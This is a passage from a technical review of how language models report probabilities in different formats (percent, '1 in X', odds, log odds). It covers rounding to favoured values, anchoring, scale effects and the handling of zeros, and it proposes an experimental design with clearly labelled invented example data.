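The 0–20 scale beat 0–100 for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B, that Dai and Wang added as a check. It also beat 0–5, 0–10 and 0–50 on average. The gains over 0–100 are modest and may depend partly on the two cut-offs that Dai and Wang used. GPT-5.2's most common value, 95, lies exactly on one of them, so a tiny change could move a large share of its answers across it. But the 0–20 scale also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for all six models, which makes it less likely that the cut-offs alone explain the result.

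Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 had little effect, but raising it to 60 had a larger one. Models kept answering near the top instead of spreading their answers between 60 and 100, even though the prompt said that 60 now meant no confidence at all. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covered just 3.1% of the range, or little more than one point. A model that still writes 95 is in effect reporting lower confidence, because 95 is only seven-eighths of the way from 60 to 100.

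Irregular scales reduced the preference for round numbers but did not remove it. On scales such as 0–73 and 14–86, about 69% to 83% of answers were still multiples of five, compared with the roughly 20% expected if models had used all values equally. On the 3–38 scale, between 8.6% and 21.2% of answers fell clearly outside the range the prompt allowed. Even changing 0–100 to 0–97 slightly lowered every model's ratio.

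Dai and Wang attribute the preference for multiples of five to how often different numbers appear in training text. In two open models they examined, multiples of five held more than 92% of the probability among the leading candidate tokens. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because models choose their written numbers using those token probabilities, so the two would match whatever the cause. GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five 88.1% of the time on MMLU when sampling at temperature 1, so the preference isn't just a result of always taking the most likely token.

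### Getting finer numbers from the digits

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same pattern and tried to correct it. They asked Qwen3-32B whether 872 movie reviews were positive or negative and how confident it was. It gave eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen3-32B's ratings and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Letting the models reason first reduced these shares only to 89% and 90%, respectively.

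Such coarse ratings make it harder to filter out unreliable answers. After discarding the least confident 23.6% of the movie-review answers, the rest were 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant discarding 39.7%, because no stated confidence value allowed a cutoff in between.

The remedy is to average the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose it writes "95", but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The tens average 87 and the units average 4, so the adjusted confidence is 91. On the movie reviews, this adjustment increased the number of different values from 8 to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers. The adjusted ratings were somewhat better at ranking answers, but no better calibrated. Across the four tasks,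 the average gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234.

The method also requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it treats the two digits as independent. Merdjanovska and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the first digit dominates. It could matter more for small probabilities. If a model is equally likely to write 0.09% and 0.10%, the method gives either 0.14% or 0.05%, depending on which the model writes.

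Averaging whole answers avoids this problem, but a rare large answer can dominate the average. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a forecasting system that weights all the candidate probabilities instead of using only the top one. If a model has a 99% chance of writing 0.001% and a 1% chance of writing 10%, the weighted average is about 0.1%, a hundred times its usual answer. That average would be correct if there were a 1% chance that the risk is as high as 10%, but misleading if the 10% is an occasional slip, and the token probabilities alone don't show which is the case.

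### Rounding near zero

These studies of favoured values measure a model's confidence in its own answers, which is mostly high. On a question with four options, a model that picks the most likely one should be at least 25% confident. The results therefore include hardly any of the tiny probabilities that matter for rare events, so they don't show how models round such probabilities.

They do give a reason to worry. If models also favour round numbers at the low end, the likely candidates are values such as 10%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The steps between them look small in percentage points but are large as ratios:

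| Neighbouring values | Difference in percentage points | Ratio | Gap in base-10 log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 0.32 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 1% and 5% | 4 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.09 | 10 | 1.00 |

Rounding could also make two formats disagree when the underlying estimate is the same. If a model rounded an estimate of 0.3%, or about 1 in 333, to the nearest power of ten, it would answer 0.1% in percent format, because 0.3 is closer to 0.1 than to 1. In "1 in X" format, it would answer 1 in 100, because 333 is closer to 100 than to 1,000, and that is 1%, ten times the first answer.

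If every power of ten is available in both formats, rounding to the nearest one can't produce a gap much larger than that. A gap of several hundred thousand, like the one in the extinction survey, would need another cause. The smallest favoured value may differ between formats. On a scale of whole percentages, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, and on the 0–20 scale that worked best for Dai and Wang, it is 5%. Even 1% is about 12,000 times the yearly risk of being struck by lightning, while the familiar phrase "one in a million" would overstate that risk by only about 20%.

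## What changes when a model is asked in another format

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that asks language models for the probabilities of the same rare events as percentages, "1 in X", odds and logarithms. So it is not yet known whether models show anything like the 600,000-fold gap in the extinction survey.

The closest studies vary something other than percent, odds and log formats, such as the top of the scale or the number of estimates, and most of them avoid tiny probabilities. For example, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares an 80% chance of success with a 20% chance of not succeeding, and includes no probabilities below 20% or above 80%. These studies still show the kinds of mistakes models make when an answer has to take another form. Some limits can also be worked out from the formats themselves, without an experiment.

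### What each format allows near zero

Some formats can't express small probabilities. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) studied whether models change their estimates to please users. One of their prompts asked for a percentage, and another asked how many times out of 10 the model would say that a statement was true. The smallest answer above zero to the second prompt is 10%, so a model has to report a 3% chance as either 0% or 10%. Whole percentages have the same problem with smaller probabilities, since 0.4% and 0.00004% both round to 0%.

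The "out of 10" question also measures something slightly different from a probability. A model that gives an event a 30% chance could reasonably answer "false" all ten times, just as the best guess for Wagner and Abend's biased coin is always "heads". Zero would then be a correct answer to the question as worded but a bad estimate of the probability.

A rounded zero can do a lot of damage in later calculations. Atwell and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what a model should believe about an outcome X after evidence E:

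P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

If the prior probability of X is 0, it stays 0 however strong the evidence is. If the prior is 0.1% and the evidence is 1,000 times more likely when X is true than when it is false, the updated probability is about 50%.

The "1 in X" format can't express zero, so a model that would have written 0% must pick some X. "1 in a million" and "1 in a billion" may then both mean "basically never". Comparing either answer with 0% by ratio is uninformative, because the ratio is infinite whichever X the model picks.

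Each format also invites its own slips. The last column shows what they would do to a risk of 1 in a million:

| Format | Smallest answer above zero | How to answer zero | Possible slip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times out of 10 | 10% | 0 | Rounding up to 1 | 100,000 times too high |
| Whole percent | 1% | 0% | Rounding up to 1% | 10,000 times too high |
| Percent with decimals | No limit | 0% | Writing the decimal, 0.000001 | 100 times too low |
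| Decimal | No limit | 0 | Writing the percentage, 0.0001 | 100 times too high |
| "1 in X" | No limit | No natural way | "Billion" for "million" | 1,000 times too low |
| Odds | No limit | 0 to 1 | Swapping the two numbers | Near-certainty |
| Log probability | No limit | Minus infinity | Dropping the minus sign | A probability above 1 |
| Log odds | No limit | Minus infinity | Dropping the minus sign | Near-certainty |

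Confusing decimals with percentages is harder to spot near zero. For a likely event, "95" can't be a decimal probability, and 0.95% is clearly too low. But "0.01" is plausible for a rare event both as a decimal, where it means 1%, and as a percentage, where it means 1 in 10,000.

The one advantage of logarithms is that rounding a base-10 logarithm to the nearest whole number changes a small probability by a factor of 3.2 at most, however small it is. The main drawback is that a small slip in the text can cause a huge error in the probability. Leaving the minus sign off base-10 log odds of −6, for example, changes the probability from one in a million to 99.9999%. Software can reject a positive log probability, because no probability is above 1, but it can't reject log odds for being positive.

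### The same problem on different scales

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, had five models answer the same problems on scales that ran from 0 to 7, 13, 15, 23 or 100, with decimals allowed. Every problem had one right answer, so any difference between scales was an error.

In some problems, a short story gave a starting probability and a piece of evidence, and the model had to combine them. Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people (figures from another part of the study). Someone who tests positive then has an 8.33% chance of having the condition. On a scale from 0 to 13, the right answer is 1.08, and a model that still answered 8.33 would be reporting a 64% chance.

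The one model that reasoned before answering, gpt-oss-120b, was off by less than half a percentage point on average on every scale. The other four made large errors on the story problems, and no scale was best for all of them:

| Average error, in percentage points | 0–7 | 0–13 | 0–15 | 0–23 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.5 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
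| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 21.4 | 25.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |

The remaining problems asked for a weighted average of two groups' success rates. There, all five models did best on the 0–100 scale.

Jhang then ran a preregistered follow-up with four models, three of them from the table. Moving from a 0–100 scale to 0–13 or 0–15 raised the average error by 6.8 points when the stories used percentages, and by 8.2 and 11.5 points when they used frequencies. The error rose even though the models copied fewer numbers from the percentage stories. On the 0–100 scale, 31% of responses to those stories contained a copied number, compared with 1% to 2% on the smaller scales.

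A change of scale alone can make a model less accurate, at least when it answers without reasoning. Faulty conversion is the obvious explanation, though Jhang's data don't identify the cause. It is also unclear how far the result applies to "1 in X", which is far more common in ordinary text than a scale from 0 to 13. Errors in percentage points are a poor measure of accuracy for rare events, since an overestimate of only 0.3 points would make a 0.01% risk look 31 times as large as it is.

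*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing formats, but for a model's confidence in its own answers to factual questions. The researchers asked for this confidence in seven ways, including a number from 0 to 1, a percentage, a number from 0 to 10 and a phrase such as "highly unlikely". After they converted the responses to one scale, the standard deviation between the seven versions averaged about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they instead reworded the instruction to answer the question.

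Some of that 9-point spread comes from the conversion. The researchers counted "almost certain", the strongest phrase available, as 95%, so a model that chose it in one version and wrote 100% in another would seem inconsistent. The paper's list of prompts also has a question about "certainty" on a scale from 0 to 10, although the text describes the scale as 0 to 1. If that isn't a misprint, it could have added to the spread.

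Larger models were more stable than those with up to 32 billion parameters when the scale or the key word changed. But even the large Mistral-123B, given ten wordings of the instruction, gave equivalent answers to a question about titanium while stating a confidence of 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times. Xia and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and it is far from typical. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also compared 0–1 and 0–100 scales, for models that grade other models' answers, and found the best calibration when models used the 0–100 scale and had room to reason about uncertainty.

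### One estimate or five

How a question is asked can change how many answers are extreme, even if the notation stays the same. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested 15 configurations (models with particular settings) on everyday scenes. A model read a short description and judged how likely a statement about it was, before and after learning something new. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby.

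In some conversations, the model had to give one percentage. In others, it gave five, each with a weight for how likely that estimate was to be right, and Jhang took the weighted average. Both versions allowed decimals.

Jhang counted an answer as an "endpoint" if it was at most 5% or at least 95%. Asking for five estimates cut the share of endpoints in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. But the answers also responded less to new information in most of them. The three original configurations show how much this varied:

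| | Endpoints, one estimate | Endpoints, five estimates | Shift after new information, one estimate | Shift after new information, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Averaging explains part of this. If five estimates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%, their plain average is 6.2%, which no longer counts as an endpoint. When Jhang used only the estimate with the highest weight, gpt-oss-120b responded slightly more to new information than it did with a single estimate. This did not help OLMo-2, so its five estimates must have had some other problem.

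The effect can be mild in a strong model. In an example from the study of scales, GPT-6.1 Sol judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked once, and its five estimates, which ran from 0.5% to 5%, had a weighted average of 1.925%. The 5% estimate still supplied about a quarter of that average, though it had only a tenth of the weight.

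*Hearsay or Fact?* shows that the percentage a model gives depends on the task around it. It can't show which way of asking is better, because nobody knows the true probabilities for these scenes. It also counts 5% and 0.0001% as the same kind of answer and pools them with answers near 100%.

### From numbers to words and back

A model that converts a number into another form and back should get the original number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this with words in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They gave 19 models random numbers from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described each probability. In a new conversation, they asked the same model what number that phrase stood for. Each model did this 150 times.

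When models translated a number into a phrase and back, most ended reasonably close to the original number. Frontier models were the most coherent, and a few models did no better than chance. Petridis and colleagues point out that a round trip can fail because the model uses only a handful of phrases, so many numbers share one, or because its translations in the two directions contradict each other. Round trips between numerical formats can fail in similar ways, since rounding loses information and a faulty conversion changes the value.

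When the models only had to interpret words, they gave higher numbers than people do for "unlikely" and "improbable". In preliminary tests, some read the scale backwards and gave higher numbers to less likely events, so the final prompts explain what 0 and 100 mean. Words are much too coarse for tiny probabilities, and the experiment used whole numbers.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested only how models turn numbers into words. They showed nine models 100 simulated forecasts of a single event and had them choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when shown the same forecasts again, but they often described a lower probability with a phrase that meant the event was more likely. Giving the models the central probability directly did not fix this, so reading the 100 forecasts wasn't the main difficulty. The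 lowest central value was 5%, which is far above the probability of a rare event.

### How strongly a number in the prompt pulls the answer

Anchoring may explain much of the extinction survey's results, and models show it too. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 business decisions, each with and without a detail that tends to bias people. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. The effect was large (a standardised effect size of 1.89), but the estimate comes from only five decisions.

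Models that reasoned were no less biased overall than comparable models that didn't, and reasoning for longer did not reliably reduce bias. The amount of reasoning varied fairly little, since GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five decisions, but with so few decisions this could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

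Jhang measured anchoring in a way that suits ratios. The models answered 50 factual questions after seeing a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, which the prompt attributed to a random number generator. The anchoring index is

ln(estimate after the high number / estimate after the low number) / ln(high number / low number)

The index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimates differ by the same factor as the numbers, which was 2.25 here. Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946, so its estimates typically differed by a factor of about 2.15, almost as much as the numbers themselves, even though the numbers were irrelevant. For gpt-oss-120b the index was 0.039, a difference of about 3%. The estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also changed very little.

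These differences between models would matter a great deal over gaps as large as those in the extinction survey. If the index stayed the same for two numbers 1,000 times apart, which nobody has checked, Qwen3-8B's estimates would differ by a factor of about 690 and gpt-oss-120b's by a factor of 1.3.

The factual questions were probably too easy, because a strong model may already know the answers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident and remain susceptible when they are not, whether or not they are right. Many sources give the yearly risk of lightning, so a model's estimate of it should be fairly hard to move. The risk of human extinction has no agreed figure, so a model's estimate of it could move a lot.

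Evidence on whether stronger models anchor less is mixed. Jhang's review cites Huang and colleagues, who found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models. It also cites Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the number. Both of the new experiments and most of the older ones put an explicit number in the prompt, whereas "answer in the form 1 in X" contains no number except the 1. It is still unknown whether a format alone can anchor a model's answer.

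### Four explanations for a difference between formats

Suppose a model says 1% in one conversation and "1 in 100,000" in another. There are four main explanations for this 1,000-fold gap, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Size of the gap | Direction | Where it should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring to the range a format suggests | Possibly many orders of magnitude | Percent answers are higher | Events without a well-known probability |
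| Rounding | Usually tenfold or less, but far more below the smallest value in use | Either way, but upwards if the model avoids zero | Just below the smallest value in use |
| Faulty conversion | Particular factors, such as 10, 100 or 1,000 | Either way | Long strings of zeros, and logarithms |
| Sampling noise | No larger than between repeats in one format | None | Questions on which the model's answers vary a lot |

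If a model picks a position on the scale and then reports the number there, as people may have done in the extinction survey, it should give higher probabilities in percent than as "1 in X". The gap should widen for rarer events, because familiar percentages don't go nearly as low as familiar "1 in X" values. The order of the risks should stay about the same, as it did for the patients in Slovic and Monahan's experiments.

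If a model rounds, it has a definite estimate but reports it in coarse steps. Its answers should then cluster on a few values, and the gap between formats should shrink if it has to give more digits. Dai and Wang found only a handful of values in confidence ratings, which is good evidence that models round. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, OLMo-2 gave exactly the same percentage before and after new information 29% of the time, which also suggests rounding.

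When a question allows only whole percentages, a model that avoids writing 0% has to answer 1% for even the rarest event, so rounding can look just like anchoring. A test for anchoring therefore has to let the model write decimals.

Conversion errors should be easier to recognise. Many of the gaps between formats would be close to a factor of 100, as when a model writes a decimal instead of a percentage. If the model shows its reasoning, the right estimate may appear there, followed by a wrong final answer. These errors should be as common for well-known risks as for obscure ones, because a model can correctly estimate the chance of being struck by lightning and still drop a zero when writing it down.

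Differences between formats may be only sampling noise, which is easy to overlook. A model that sometimes gives 1% and sometimes 0.001% for the same question can seem inconsistent between formats if it is asked only once in each. If noise is the only cause, the typical answers should be similar across formats after enough repeats.

Comparing a model's average answers across formats works only if the answers are combined sensibly. Suppose a model answers 1 in 100 half the time and 1 in 10,000 the other half, whatever the format. Averaging the percentages gives 0.505%, or about 1 in 198, while averaging the X values in "1 in X" answers gives 1 in 5,050. The averages differ by a factor of about 25, although the model gave the same answers in both formats. Averaging the log probabilities gives 1 in 1,000 for both.

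More than one explanation could be true at once. To tell them apart, researchers will need to ask questions repeatedly in every format, including some about events whose probability is known. For small models that answer immediately, conversion errors look quite likely, given how badly they handled Jhang's unfamiliar scales. For the strongest models, anchoring is the bigger worry, because being good at arithmetic doesn't give them a starting estimate.

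### Why the formats might agree

A reasoning model may estimate the probability once and then convert it correctly to each format. Its answers would then agree across formats, and the extinction survey would be a poor guide to how models behave.

In Jhang's study of scales, the reasoning model was almost perfect on all five scales. In a later experiment in the study, four models had an average error of 5.05 points on story problems when they answered directly, and 0.76 points when prompted to work through the arithmetic. On weighted averages, the error fell from 7.89 points to zero. Converting 0.002% to "1 in 50,000" is easier than either kind of problem.

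Forecasting studies also found that changing the prompt had little effect. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on real-world forecasting questions and found that most models' calibration remained stable when the wording or the method of getting a probability changed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions with four older models. A prompt that encouraged thinking in frequencies lowered the average forecast only from 45.3% to 42.7%, and its small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Warning the models about anchoring made almost no difference to accuracy.

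Neither study provides much evidence about tiny probabilities. Calibration can stay stable even when answers about single events differ widely, and all the answers in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment were percentages, mostly from the middle of the range.

Models may also reason in one notation whatever format the question asks for. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) found that models solving probability problems strongly favored percentages and decimals, and only partly followed instructions to use frequencies. A model with this habit would estimate a risk in percent and then convert it to the requested format, so its answers would match across formats.

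If a model answered in another format by converting its percent answer, its habits from the percent format would carry over. A model that rarely goes below 1% would then answer "1 in 100" even for a one-in-a-million risk, and the two answers would match.

A model can also convert estimates correctly between formats without making the same estimate each time. Jhang's problems supplied all the numbers, so every conversation had the same starting point. A question about human extinction supplies no numbers, so the model has to come up with a new estimate in each conversation, and the requested format is already in the prompt when it starts to reason. A strong reasoning model would probably give matching answers about lightning, where it can recall a published figure. It could convert just as well when asked about extinction and still give two very different answers, because it started from different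 estimates.

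## How to test whether the formats agree

A strong model may give matching answers about lightning and conflicting ones about extinction, so a fair test needs both kinds of question. Jhang tested each answer scale with each way of asking, and Potash measured gaps in log odds between answers from separate conversations. An experiment on formats can use both methods, but it also needs to cover tiny probabilities.

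### Choosing the questions

Sixty questions would be enough for a first test. Twenty should have known frequencies, such as yearly deaths from a particular cause, rare diseases and lottery jackpots. Another 20 should be about chances that anyone can calculate, such as the 1 in 1,048,576 chance that 20 fair coins all land heads. The last 20 should be questions with no agreed answer, such as the risk of human extinction by 2100.

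The first two groups should cover probabilities from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 million, with similar numbers of questions at each order of magnitude. Researchers can then see whether the formats disagree more as events get rarer.

Each question has to state the period, the place and the outcome. The yearly chance of being struck by lightning in the United States is 1 in 1,222,000, while the lifetime chance of dying from a strike is about 1 in 300,000. If a question only mentions "the risk from lightning", a model might give the first number in percent and the second as "1 in X". The model would then look inconsistent by a factor of four, although both answers were right.

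### Asking each question

The model should answer each question in five formats (percent, decimal, "1 in X", odds and base-10 log probability), both with and without a list of reference events. Each of these ten versions needs several answers, for example four to each of three wordings. For 60 questions, that makes 60 × 5 × 2 × 12 = 7,200 short conversations per model, in random order. At the cost per answer that Potash reports, this would cost about $18 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $320 for Grok 4.7.

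Each answer needs its own conversation, because a model that can see its percent answer only has to convert it to the other formats. Andrews and Sarkar found clear contradictions in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts when they asked 14 questions about a stock separately, but the contradictions almost disappeared when they put all 14 in one prompt.

The prompts should be identical apart from the format and the list, and should contain no stray numbers. Andrews and Sarkar found that the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made forecasts significantly less coherent. An instruction such as "for example, 5%" could easily reduce coherence more, so it's safer to use a placeholder, as Jhang did with "NN%". The prompt should also allow decimals, give the base of the logarithm and say whether the odds are for or against the event.

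The list is shown or withheld separately from the format because the extinction survey changed both at once. Suppose a model's typical answers to one question were as follows (invented numbers):

| | Without reference events | With reference events |
|---|---|---|
| Percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A researcher who copied the survey would see only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ by a factor of 1,000. The other two cells show that the notation accounts for a factor of 10 and the list for a factor of 100. If the gap between formats were much larger with the list than without it, the effects of the notation and the list would be reinforcing each other.

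The list should use the same notation as the answer and leave out the event in question. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that several members of the public picked whichever probability was lowest, so some of the conversations should use a shorter list without the rarest events.

Software then has to read the answers, which is risky when the probabilities are tiny. After Potash reread all the saved responses under one set of rules, 125 of Claude Haiku 5.5's recorded answers changed. A program that reads "1 in 3 million" as "1 in 3" is off by a factor of a million, so someone should check the most extreme answers by hand.

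### From answers to a format difference

The first step is to convert every answer to base-10 log odds, L. The next is to take the median L for each question in each format. The format difference is one median minus the other:

D = median L in percent − median L in "1 in X"

If D is 2, the odds implied by the percent answer are 100 times higher than those from the other format, and for a rare event the probability is also about 100 times higher. If D is −1, they are ten times lower.

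Even a consistent model would rarely show a gap of exactly zero between formats, because its answers vary. Researchers can measure how large a gap this variation can cause by randomly splitting the 12 answers given as percentages into two groups of six, comparing the groups' medians, and repeating this many times. They can do the same with the "1 in X" answers. A difference between formats is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the gaps between halves of the same format.

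Repeating an identical prompt can make a model look more consistent than it is, so the experiment needs several wordings. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions in Andrews and Sarkar's main test. In Potash's results, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency, 0.26 in natural log odds. After Potash subtracted the part that varied with the wording, GLM's fell to 0.11, which could be zero, while Gemini's was 0.28. (The second measure gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the first.) Averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's.

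With 60 questions, it's worth reporting both the median of D and the median of its absolute value. If a model's answers in percent are ten times too high on half the questions and ten times too low on the rest, the signed differences cancel out, but the typical gap is still tenfold. Consistently higher answers in percent would suggest anchoring, while gaps in both directions would fit conversion errors better.

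Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. A factor of ten (D = 1) is reasonable, since rounding alone can produce a gap of about that size. Jhang set such thresholds for 45 tests before collecting the main data. Eleven tests showed a reliable effect in one direction, but only one effect was reliably larger than its threshold.

### What to do with zeros

An answer of 0% has no log odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Researchers therefore need a rule for zeros, and the rule can decide the result. Suppose a model always answers 0% in percent and always "1 in 1,000,000" in the other format:

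| Rule | Apparent format difference |
|---|---|
| Replace 0% with 0.5% | +3.7 (percent about 5,000 times higher) |
| Replace 0% with 1 in a million | 0 (perfect agreement) |
| Replace 0% with 1 in a billion | −3 (percent 1,000 times lower) |
| Raise every answer below 1% to 1% | 0 (perfect agreement) |
| Leave out the zeros | None, because no percent answers remain |

Potash used the fourth rule, with a matching upper limit of 99%. These limits made sense for questions whose true answers lay between 10% and 90%, but for rare events they would erase nearly everything of interest. They mattered even in Potash's data, where between 2.5% and 7.1% of each model's answers were exactly 0 or 1. Moving the limits to 0.1% and 99.9% raised Gemini's average inconsistency from 0.26 to 0.37 in natural log odds, which made Gemini look less consistent than GLM.

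Leaving out zeros can create the gap between formats that the experiment is meant to detect. If a model answers 0% seven times and 1% five times, dropping the zeros raises the median from 0% to 1%. The "1 in X" format has no zeros to drop, so the rule raises only the percent results.

A better rule is to keep the zeros and rank them below every other answer. The median then doesn't depend on what number a zero stands for, as long as fewer than half the answers are zero. If half or more are zero, researchers can't calculate an exact difference between formats, and should say only that the median is below the smallest positive answer in that format. They should also report how often each format produced zeros. They have to choose the rule, whatever it is, before seeing the answers, because otherwise they could pick the row of the table that gives the result they want.

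Researchers also need a rule for missing answers, since a model may refuse more often in one format than in another. Jhang replaced missing percentages with 0 or 100, whichever was worse for the hypothesis, and one apparent effect stopped being statistically reliable. Both replacements are infinite in log odds, but researchers can still use the median. They can rank the missing answers lowest, then highest, and see whether the conclusion changes.

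### An invented example

The following answers are made up. A model estimates the chance that an asteroid impact will kill at least a million people this century. It gives five estimates in each of three formats, without reference events.

| | Answers | Base-10 log odds, in order | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent | 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% | −3.30, −3.00, −3.00, −2.70, −2.30 | −3.00 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 100,000, 50,000, 1 million, 100,000, 200,000 | −6.00, −5.30, −5.00, −5.00, −4.70 | −5.00 |
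| Odds | 1 to 999, 9,999, 1,999, 4,999, 999 | −4.00, −3.70, −3.30, −3.00, −3.00 | −3.30 |

The difference between percent and "1 in X" is −3.00 − (−5.00) = 2.00, or a factor of 100. Within each of these formats, the middle three answers span only 0.30, or a factor of two. The lowest percent answer (1 in 2,000) is 25 times the highest "1 in X" answer (1 in 50,000). If the format made no difference, all 252 ways of dividing the ten answers into two groups of five would be equally likely, and only 2 of them would leave no overlap between the groups.

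Percent and odds differ by 0.30, but the middle three odds answers span 0.70, so these data give no reason to think that the two formats disagree. Odds and "1 in X" differ by 1.70, a factor of 50, and their answers don't overlap. The model is therefore inconsistent on this question, because its "1 in X" answers differ from those in the other two formats.

If two answers differ by a factor of exactly 100, the model may have confused decimals with percentages. For example, it may have estimated 0.001, misread it as 0.001%, and written "1 in 100,000" instead of "1 in 1,000". A simple check is to ask the model to convert 0.1% to "1 in X". If it gets this right every time, it becomes more likely that the model started from a different estimate in each format.

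If the model had answered 0% instead of 0.05%, the median for the percent format would still be −3.00, and the conclusion would not change. A researcher who used the mean of the log odds would have to make up a value for the zero.

Measuring disagreement in percentage points would hide large inconsistencies about rare events. The average answer is 0.19% in percent format and 0.0009% in "1 in X" format, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points. A harmless shift from 40% to 45% on another question would count about 26 times as much. An average over all 60 questions would therefore mostly measure small disagreements about common events, and a model could look almost perfectly consistent even if its answers about every rare event differed a hundredfold between formats.

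### Betting against inconsistent answers

An older way to test forecasters without knowing what will happen is to check whether their answers are logically consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) uses ten such checks. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another, which also applies when testing formats, is that two questions with the same meaning must get the same probability.

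Their main measure, arbitrage, is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The two answers act as prices in a market, and the trader can move each price to a new value. Moving a price from p₀ to p earns the trader ln(p/p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster says 70% to one version of a question and 40% to the other:

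1. The trader moves both prices to the same value, because only one probability can be right.
2. The best value is the one that earns the same whether or not the event happens. This is the midpoint of the two answers in log odds, here 55.5%.
3. If the event happens, the trader earns ln(0.555/0.7) + ln(0.555/0.4) = −0.232 + 0.327 = 0.095.
4. If it doesn't, the trader earns ln(0.445/0.3) + ln(0.445/0.6) = 0.394 − 0.299 = 0.095.

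The guaranteed profit is 0.095, and it would be zero if the answers matched. For any two answers p and q to the same question, it is

V = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01, which is about the score for answers of 50% and 60%. By this standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 56% of the same-meaning checks on questions from prediction markets.

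The formula applies directly to two formats. If a model gives 1% in one and "1 in 100,000" in the other, then p = 0.01, q = 0.00001 and V = 0.0094. These answers pass the test even though they differ by a factor of 1,000.

| Two answers to one question | Ratio | Gap in base-10 log odds | Arbitrage profit V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.010 | Fail |
| 1% and 10% | 10 | 1.04 | 0.050 | Fail |
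| 0.1% and 1% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.0047 | Pass |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1% | 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.0094 | Pass |
| 1 in 100,000 and 0.1% | 100 | 2.00 | 0.0008 | Pass |
| 1 in 30 million and 2% | 600,000 | 5.79 | 0.020 | Fail |

Paleka and colleagues describe their measure as more sensitive near 0 and 1. That is true for gaps of equal size in percentage points, since 0.01% against 1.01% scores about 80 times as much as 50% against 51%. But when two small probabilities differ by a fixed ratio, such as tenfold, the score falls to about a tenth each time both become ten times smaller.

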